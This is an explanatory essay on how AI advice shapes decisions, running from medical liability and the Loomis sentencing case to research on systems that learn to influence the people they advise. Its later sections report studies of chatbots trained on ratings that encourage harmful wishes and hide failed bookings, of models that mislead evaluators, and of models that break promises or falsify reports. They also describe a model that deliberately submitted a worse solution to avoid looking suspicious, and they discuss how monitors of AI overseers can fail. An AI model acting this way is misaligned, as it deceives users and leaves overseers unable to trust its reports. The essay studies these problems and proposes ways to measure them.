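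Doctors judge other doctors in a similar way. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated a doctor who followed it at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it at 4.74. German physicians were more lenient, at 6.03 and 5.31, but showed a similar gap. When the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference to the ratings in any group. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which came from an earlier sample of 2,000 people.

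None of these experiments included a flag that the doctor never saw. Jurors might treat the missed tumor like a case without AI, in which just over half sided with the patient, or like one in which the AI was right and nearly three quarters did. They might also blame the hospital, but the experiments asked only about the doctor. Participants also read a short summary instead of sitting through a trial. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading a scan twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

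These attitudes may cause some of the over-treatment that an advice policy tries to prevent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) analyzed 53,880 scans for blood clots in the lungs and found that when the AI reported a clot, radiologists disagreed with it less over time. It gives fear of liability and growing trust as possible reasons. If radiologists order biopsies for flagged spots because they fear lawsuits, a reliance model will record this as misuse of the flags and start hiding them. A hospital that defended its radiologists when they had good reasons to disagree with the AI might not need to hide the flags.

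### The American rule on advice that doctors can check

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly according to whether a doctor can check its advice for herself. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the exemption's four conditions:

- The software does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
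- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets her independently review the basis for the recommendations it presents, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The system that flagged the tumor fails the condition about images, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its results. A program that suggests cholesterol drugs from a patient's records could qualify. If it doesn't, the law treats it as a device but doesn't ban it.

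An advice policy fits awkwardly into this exemption. The law refers to recommendations that the software "presents". Taken literally, this means a doctor must be able to review the drugs on her screen but need not be able to review one that the policy removed. The FDA's guidance gives reasons to read the law more broadly. Its definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, and it says that recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information. A reliance model might also fail the condition about medical information, because it analyzes the doctor's past decisions as well as the patient's records.

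On the other hand, the FDA accepts that exempt software will "influence" decisions, provided it isn't intended to replace or direct a doctor's judgment. The FDA also recommends putting the most relevant information first and making more detail available, as a display with a reveal button would. The guidance is not binding and doesn't discuss advice policies, so a vendor could reasonably argue either way.

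### State v. Loomis

Judges who use risk scores remain responsible for their sentences, but an American court has limited how they may use the scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

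Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the facts about his record used in the scores, and that he and the judge had seen the same copy of the scores. But they ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry written cautions, for example that the scores describe groups and not individuals. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

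That distinction is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said later that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but people often can't tell how much advice has influenced them. Albright estimates that a recommendation changed bail decisions in Kentucky without giving judges any new information about the defendant. A judge swayed by a score can usually find other reasons that support the same sentence.

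The decision offers less protection to a defendant when a policy has withheld his low score. Neither he nor the judge has seen the score, so they have equal access to it, and the sentence doesn't rest on it. He could answer that the court wanted judges to have as much information as possible and dealt with the risk of misuse by adding warnings instead of hiding the scores.

Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from the company. With an advice policy, a court would have to understand both the score and the rule that hid it.

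### Remedies

A log of withheld advice is the simplest remedy, and the others mostly depend on it. But keeping records can change how doctors behave. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) reports that radiologists agreed with an AI more often, including when it was wrong, if they knew its reading would stay in the patient's file. A radiologist can't defer to a flag she hasn't seen, but if she knows a lawyer may later find withheld flags in the log, she might order a biopsy whenever the AI shows her no advice. Keeping the log outside the patient's file might reduce that fear, but it would also make the patient less likely to find the log.

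Shared liability would give the hospital and vendor a financial reason to care about the four extra missed cancers. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, points out that opaque AI makes it hard to prove what caused an error, and therefore who is liable. Patients with missed cancers also sue, while the 140 people who avoided a biopsy never find out that they did. A hospital that has to pay whenever a withheld flag proves correct may decide to show every flag, even if withholding some is better for patients overall.

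A hospital could instead pay compensation without requiring proof of fault. Four patients in every thousand have a cancer missed because the policy spares the others a biopsy, so they have a fair claim even if the policy was right. Nobody can tell which four of the ten missed cancers the flag would have caught. But if each missed cancer causes a similar loss, paying all ten patients 40% of their loss costs the same as paying those four in full.

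An audit of the policy can find harm that no single case would reveal. The auditors would show the flags in some randomly chosen cases and compare how many cancers radiologists missed with and without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the table, they would need about 170 cancers in each group, or more than 11,000 flagged patients in all. One hospital might take years to see that many, so a regulator or the vendor would have to combine results from several hospitals. An audit could lead to a better policy, but it would not help the patient whose tumor the radiologist missed.

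Affected people could also have a right to learn what a system withheld, which would go further than the explanation and data-access rights in European law. But if the hospital told each patient about a withheld flag immediately, many would ask their doctors about it, and the unnecessary biopsies would return. Patients told only after a later diagnosis could seek compensation, but they would have lost the chance of earlier treatment.

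A defendant would need to know his risk score before the hearing, while his lawyer could still use it. But lawyers would mention only low scores. Judges would soon assume that a defendant had a high score if his lawyer didn't mention it, so withholding the scores from judges would no longer keep the scores from influencing the decision.

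## Do systems trained on human decisions learn to influence people?

Practice Fusion's staff chose to promote opioids, and the hospital in the missed-tumor example accepted a goal that weighed cancers against biopsies. But a system can also learn to steer people without anyone intending it if its training rewards depend on what people decide or approve.

The system's advice changes what a doctor believes, her belief changes her decision, and her decision determines the reward. Training reinforces whatever advice raised the reward. Better advice can raise the reward, but so can advice that makes her more trusting, more anxious or easier to please.

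### A goal that rewards changing people

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say a policy influences someone if it makes their beliefs and wishes change differently from how they would have changed if the AI system had done nothing. A training goal creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores highest on it influences the person in this sense.

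Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him one or do nothing. The first one costs the AI 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at plus 100. If doing nothing always scores zero, the totals are:

| Steps counted | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
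| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

Over two steps, the policies tie. Doing nothing is then one of the best policies, so there is no incentive to influence Bob. Over three or more steps, the best policy always converts him. He ends up satisfied, judged by his new standards, though he would have objected at the start.

The scores would be the same if the AI had taught someone who hated exercise to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not show whose wishes should count. An incentive to influence people is therefore not always bad. Even an accuracy policy has one, so a hospital needs to know which kinds of influence its goal rewards.

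The paper also proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a system optimized over a long enough horizon always has an incentive to influence a person if changing that person permanently raises the average reward. This is because the lasting gain eventually outweighs any initial loss. Suppose a system loses 40 accepted recommendations while winning over a skeptical doctor, who then accepts five more a month. The system makes up the loss after eight months.

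### Correct answers and accepted answers

The strength of the incentive depends on what training counts as success. Suppose a doctor and an AI each choose one of two diagnoses for each of 100 patients. Her first diagnosis is right for 80 patients and the AI's is right for 90. They disagree about 20 patients, and the AI is right about 15 of those. She accepts the AI's diagnosis for ten of the 20, and it is right for eight of those ten. The AI could instead repeat her first diagnosis every time, and she would always accept it.

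| What the system shows | Advice accepted | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's diagnosis | 90 | 86 |
| The doctor's own first diagnosis | 100 | 80 |

Training an AI to get its advice accepted favors repeating what the doctor already thinks. Training it for user satisfaction or continued use could do the same, since people may prefer software that agrees with them. Training it for correct diagnoses favors giving its own answer.

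A policy scored on correct answers can gain by influencing which answers are recorded as correct, though it gains nothing from flattery. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a system's answer affects the outcome used to score it. For example, an AI's low estimate of cancer risk may persuade a doctor not to order a biopsy. If the patient has cancer but nobody finds it, the estimate is recorded as correct.

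Incomplete records can also shift a policy's threshold. In the missed-tumor example, the policy would have shown the AI's flags only if a missed cancer counted more than 35 times as much as an unnecessary biopsy. If the hospital's records contain only half of the missed cancers, that threshold doubles to 70.

Bail records have a similar gap, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. If every detention counts as correct, a policy can improve its score by steering judges toward detention. Noti and Chen avoided this by using only records of defendants whom judges had released.

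Optimizing over a long horizon can also create an incentive to influence people, even when only correct answers are rewarded. The policy in *When not to help* let a simulated user make some mistakes so that she would pay more attention to later advice. If each case were optimized separately, letting her make mistakes would bring no benefit.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) clearly demonstrates that language models can learn to influence users in harmful ways from user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process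 with the new version.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking tickets | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, avoid the subject or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the harms |
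| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The chatbot almost never behaved harmfully at first, except sometimes when advising on risky choices. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users rate harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2% rated it well, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and treat the rest properly. It told them apart by details in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, though the result also occurred when they weren't described as gullible. Unlike an individual reliance model, which is designed to predict each person's reaction, this chatbot learned to distinguish between people just by being trained on their ratings.

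Such targeting is hard to detect with an average. If everyone used a chatbot equally and it encouraged harm in nine out of ten conversations with 2% of its users, those conversations would make up only 1.8% of the total. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model.

The researchers tried two fixes. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. It might ask whether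 they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies it detected but not this subtler tactic, so training still rewarded it.

When the researchers had the chatbot reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so asking it for its reasons would not have helped much.

The researchers used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful replies. They acknowledge that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would do so. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to one small model.

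### Evidence from real users

Companies have since tested training on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They tested each version on at least a million prompts. The version trained with the strongest incentive to earn hearts got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

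Part of the gain came from exploiting the measure. Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations unnecessarily. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers did not measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or wishes.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more worrying case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Some expert testers had thought its behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, but could not isolate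 their effect because it had made several changes at once.

At least one product team has avoided training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users seldom approve of a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer, and often give a thumbs-up when a conversation ends with pleasantries. The team now uses predicted user reactions only as one factor in ranking possible replies.

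The broadest evidence about real conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace her moral judgment with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterward.

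Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI and regretted it. These two rates are probably underestimates, because people may not notice the harm or return to report it.

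In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. When there were signs of actual harm, people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their values gave much lower ones, often because they regretted it. Training on ratings would therefore tend to reward influence that people don't recognize and discourage influence they regret. This evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

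These findings do not show that training on approval caused the behavior. Many users asked the AI to confirm their beliefs or make their decisions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither increased nor reduced such answers by much. The model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, which seems to have weakened the bias in raw ratings but did not reliably steer the AI away from disempowering answers.

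### Changing what the training rewards

One remedy is to score advice before anyone reacts to it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards each step by how useful an overseer expects it to be and ignores what the step leads to. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were very easy to pass. With MONA, the model's measured score was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

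A hospital could likewise have specialists judge each piece of advice before the doctor sees it. The system would then gain nothing by making her more trusting. But the hospital would lose the data on how doctors respond, and the value of showing them advice depends on their responses. Specialists might not have guessed, for example, that good advice about emails would make people less accurate in Giacchetta and colleagues' data. The system would also have an incentive to impress the specialists, and MONA does not prevent flattery that works in a single reply.

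Another remedy is to leave certain effects on people out of the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) with a simulated agent that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point by a long one. A person blocks the short path, but the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training rewards pushing them. The revised goal scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent can still use the short path.

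However, advice works by changing beliefs. If the score ignored every change in a doctor's beliefs, showing advice would score no higher than withholding it. A hospital would have to count changes in her beliefs about the patient but ignore changes in her trust in the AI or her general willingness to treat. These changes are hard to separate because any of them could lead her to prescribe more often.

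This method also needs a model of how the person would have changed without the AI. In a simulation of content recommendations, the revised goal slowed changes in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But an AI can still change people when it has no incentive to do so. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences shifted even when the recommendations were random.

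Shortening the horizon removes the reward for slowly changing people, but it can hide long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but loses users' trust later. A system scored only on today's clicks isn't penalized for that loss. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That might reduce flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward changing what satisfies them. A short horizon is also not enough to prevent manipulation. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns.

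Judging every outcome by the person's original wishes can keep people in views they would otherwise outgrow. If a doctor starts out prescribing too many antibiotics, a policy that serves her original standards would keep helping her overprescribe. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing influence only if the person would prefer the result to having no AI, judged by both her original wishes and any she might later have. This rule prevents the AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but in his case it also leaves the AI with nothing to do. They compare eight possible goals and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings.

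A hospital could instead have someone other than the advised doctor evaluate the system, as Kenton and colleagues suggest for language models. Williams and colleagues note that a system usually has no information about a separate evaluator, so it can't learn to exploit that person's weaknesses. It could still learn tactics that work on most evaluators, as their filtering experiment suggests. A second doctor also costs money and may not know what the first learned by examining the patient.

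Biopsy results are much harder to influence than a colleague's opinion, but they exist only for patients someone decided to test. A hospital would have to follow up a random sample of the patients doctors cleared to find the cancers that its policy leads them to miss. Most of those patients would be healthy, so the hospital might offer them a later scan instead of a biopsy.

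## What changes when the people advised are supervising the AI?

A hospital can check its advice policy against biopsies that the AI had no part in. An AI company deciding whether to release a new model has a harder job, because AI has often prepared part of the evidence, and sometimes that AI is a version of the same model. The people who evaluate, approve or correct an AI system are its overseers. They make the formal decision based on reports, summaries and test results, so they are decision-makers who receive advice.

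Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had often asked for more data before a final review. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without structured safety documentation. Whoever prepares that documentation has a good deal of influence over whether the run continues.

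### How much of the evidence AI prepares

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they go in. Anthropic calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. Another Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and it put the success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anyone who uses that figure to decide how closely to check Claude's work is relying on Claude's assessment of it.

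Anthropic measured AI's share of its research in a similar way. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out a sample of tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was. Closely related models could make the same mistakes, though the ratings may well be right.

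People read very little of the underlying record. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that human reviewers get the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. If 100 of the flagged transcripts contained a serious problem, a good ranking would fill the reviewers' list with them. But if the ranking always missed this kind of problem, the reviewers would see none of them and might conclude that all was well. Without the ranking, they would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts, 60 times as many as they do now, to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

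### Why this adviser is different

Unlike the hospital's AI, which reports on a patient, an AI that summarizes its own work for an overseer is reporting on its own conduct. The overseer's verdict may decide whether the company retrains the AI or stops using it. If the verdict also supplies the training reward, the AI has an incentive to influence the overseer. The overseer may also be relying on the AI to choose the tests, run them and write up the results. BigFarm also designed its own test for the judge, but it at least had to disclose the design.

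The outcome view's defense of selective advice is weaker when the people advised are supervising the AI. Suppose an AI finds 200 anomalies in a model's test results and leaves 30 out of its summary because reviewers tend to overreact to that kind and delay releases needlessly. A hospital could defend the same policy by testing whether withholding information helped. But if the anomalies are in the AI's own behavior, leaving them out also removes the evidence overseers would need to check whether the omission was justified.

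The AI may also follow an advice policy that nobody wrote. Giacchetta and colleagues fitted their reliance model to recorded decisions, so a hospital could inspect it and explain it to doctors. But a language model trained on people's verdicts can learn, as a by-product, what they tend to accept, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned which users would reward harmful encouragement. If the company doesn't know its model has such a policy, it can't disclose it, and overseers can't consent to it.

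### Rewarding what convinces people

Developers often train a language model by collecting people's verdicts on sample answers, building a second model to predict those verdicts, and then training the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. This rewards correct answers over mistakes that people would spot, but a convincing wrong answer whose mistake they would miss scores as high as a right one.

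If evaluators approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time will have 65% of its answers approved. The model could raise that to 70% by being right 60% of the time, or by staying as inaccurate as before and getting 50% of its wrong answers approved. The training reward is the same either way, so training will favor whichever is easier to learn.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on people, using models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. In the reading task, 35 evaluators read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew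 whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of people's verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

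Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first version of the reading task, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

The reading models sometimes supported wrong answers with real fragments of the passage, which caused trouble even for people who checked the quotations. They also invented evidence, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often than before.

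The programming result comes closest to a reliance model that nobody designed, because training fitted the AI's mistakes to the way people checked for them. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, so they used two simple tests as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the AI produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, although it had never seen those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on testing.

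Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. A developer can train models this way wherever it can establish the right answer, as with a program that has thorough tests, but it is much harder to score whether a model is safe to release.

### When the grader and the users want different things

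Automated graders now score much of the work models do in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns to follow its grader even against the wishes of its users or developers. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

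The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy's documents reversed the preferences. A model that simply liked one style would use it in both cases, whereas a model that followed the grader would switch. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the run.

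Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

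The late version was either the most honest or the least honest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in the test closest to an AI preparing information for its overseers, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. If such a model knows that honest reports score well, an overseer can learn little from its honest reports about what it would write otherwise. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), warns that a good score on an alignment test may no longer distinguish models that share their developers' aims from models that please the grader.

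The study doesn't show that models select true information to steer human overseers. The grader was automated, no person used the reports to make a decision, and most of the tasks were short programming tasks. The evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues mention one case of selection, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It chose what to show by predicting how someone would react, but one incident can't establish how common this is.

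### Does influence grow with capability?

Overseers have good reason to listen more to a more capable adviser. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. A Claude judge with access to each session's outcome rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor. Still, researchers who see such results will probably follow Claude more often and check it less, and they will usually be right to do so.

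A model's influence can also grow without any gain in its ability, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Smith and colleagues' manipulative chatbot shifted people's beliefs too, but those people weren't trained reviewers with access to test logs. None of these experiments gave the same overseers reports from weaker and stronger models trained in the same way, so they are clearer evidence for an effect of the training goal than for an effect of capability.

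Overseers could make fewer mistakes in total with a stronger model, even if it is more persuasive when it is wrong. If 20% of a weaker model's reports are wrong and overseers approve 30% of those, they approve 60 wrong reports in every thousand. If only 5% of a stronger model's reports are wrong, overseers might approve 60% of those and still approve only 30 wrong reports in every thousand. But this reasoning applies only to honest mistakes. If a model leaves its own misconduct out of reports because such omissions have earned approval, there is no reason to expect a more capable model to do so less often.

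### Evidence the AI did not prepare

Unlike a doctor, overseers can run the same AI a thousand times on slightly different tasks, compare its report with computer logs, and plant problems to see whether it reports them. They can also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as the company's internal risk teams have. Outsiders have less stake in a release, but if they work from summaries written by the company's AI, they will miss whatever it left out.

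Using several models to check a report helps to the extent that they make different mistakes, just as competing advisers can't correct a bias they all share. Suppose each checker misses a serious omission 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, two checkers both miss it 4% of the time, and three all miss it 0.8% of the time. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, two both miss it about 11% of the time, and adding a third only lowers that to about 10%. Models trained on similar data with similar methods could easily have such blind spots.

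Overseers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of reading what it writes. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These included episodes where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, so overseers who read only the model's output would have missed it.

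Such tools can fail on the cases that matter here. A method that had detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model's misleading programs. Perhaps a model that has only learned to write plausible programs has no internal signal that marks the wrong ones. The tools have improved since 2024, and Anthropic now uses some of them in its working monitors. But in December 2026 its interpretability team, which develops them, said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

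### What to measure

Researchers could test the concern directly by having reviewers judge models whose flaws the researchers already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one suitable model, which exploits biases in its reward model and conceals that it does so. It was modeled on one that four human teams had investigated earlier. Researchers could mix flawed models with sound ones and randomly assign reviewers to work from the raw evidence, a report by the model under review, or a report by an unrelated model. All reviewers would get the same amount of time.

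The main result would be the share of flawed models that reviewers approve. The researchers would also need the share of sound models rejected, because a reviewer could avoid approving any flawed model by rejecting every model. They would need about 290 judgments of flawed models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful approvals from 20% to 30%. They could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. The concern would grow if reviewers who relied on a model's own report approved more flawed models than reviewers who had the raw evidence, and if that gap widened from one generation to the next. It would shrink if the reports increasingly helped reviewers find the flaws.

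That experiment doesn't show whether a report misleads by accident or because the model has learned what its readers accept. The method of implanted documents might show which. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggested using it to study sycophancy. To apply it to reports, researchers would teach one copy of a model that its overseers want to release a product, and another copy that its overseers want to be cautious. Both copies would then report on the same ten known faults. A system that only informs should list the same faults either way. If the report for the cautious overseers listed nine faults and the other report listed five, the model would be selecting faults by expected reaction, even if every sentence in both reports were true.

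A developer could run this test at several stages of training, while it is still fairly easy to change course. It would have to interpret a shrinking gap carefully, because the model might have stopped selecting advice by predicted response, or it might have recognized the test. Højmark and colleagues warn that more advanced models may recognize implanted beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.
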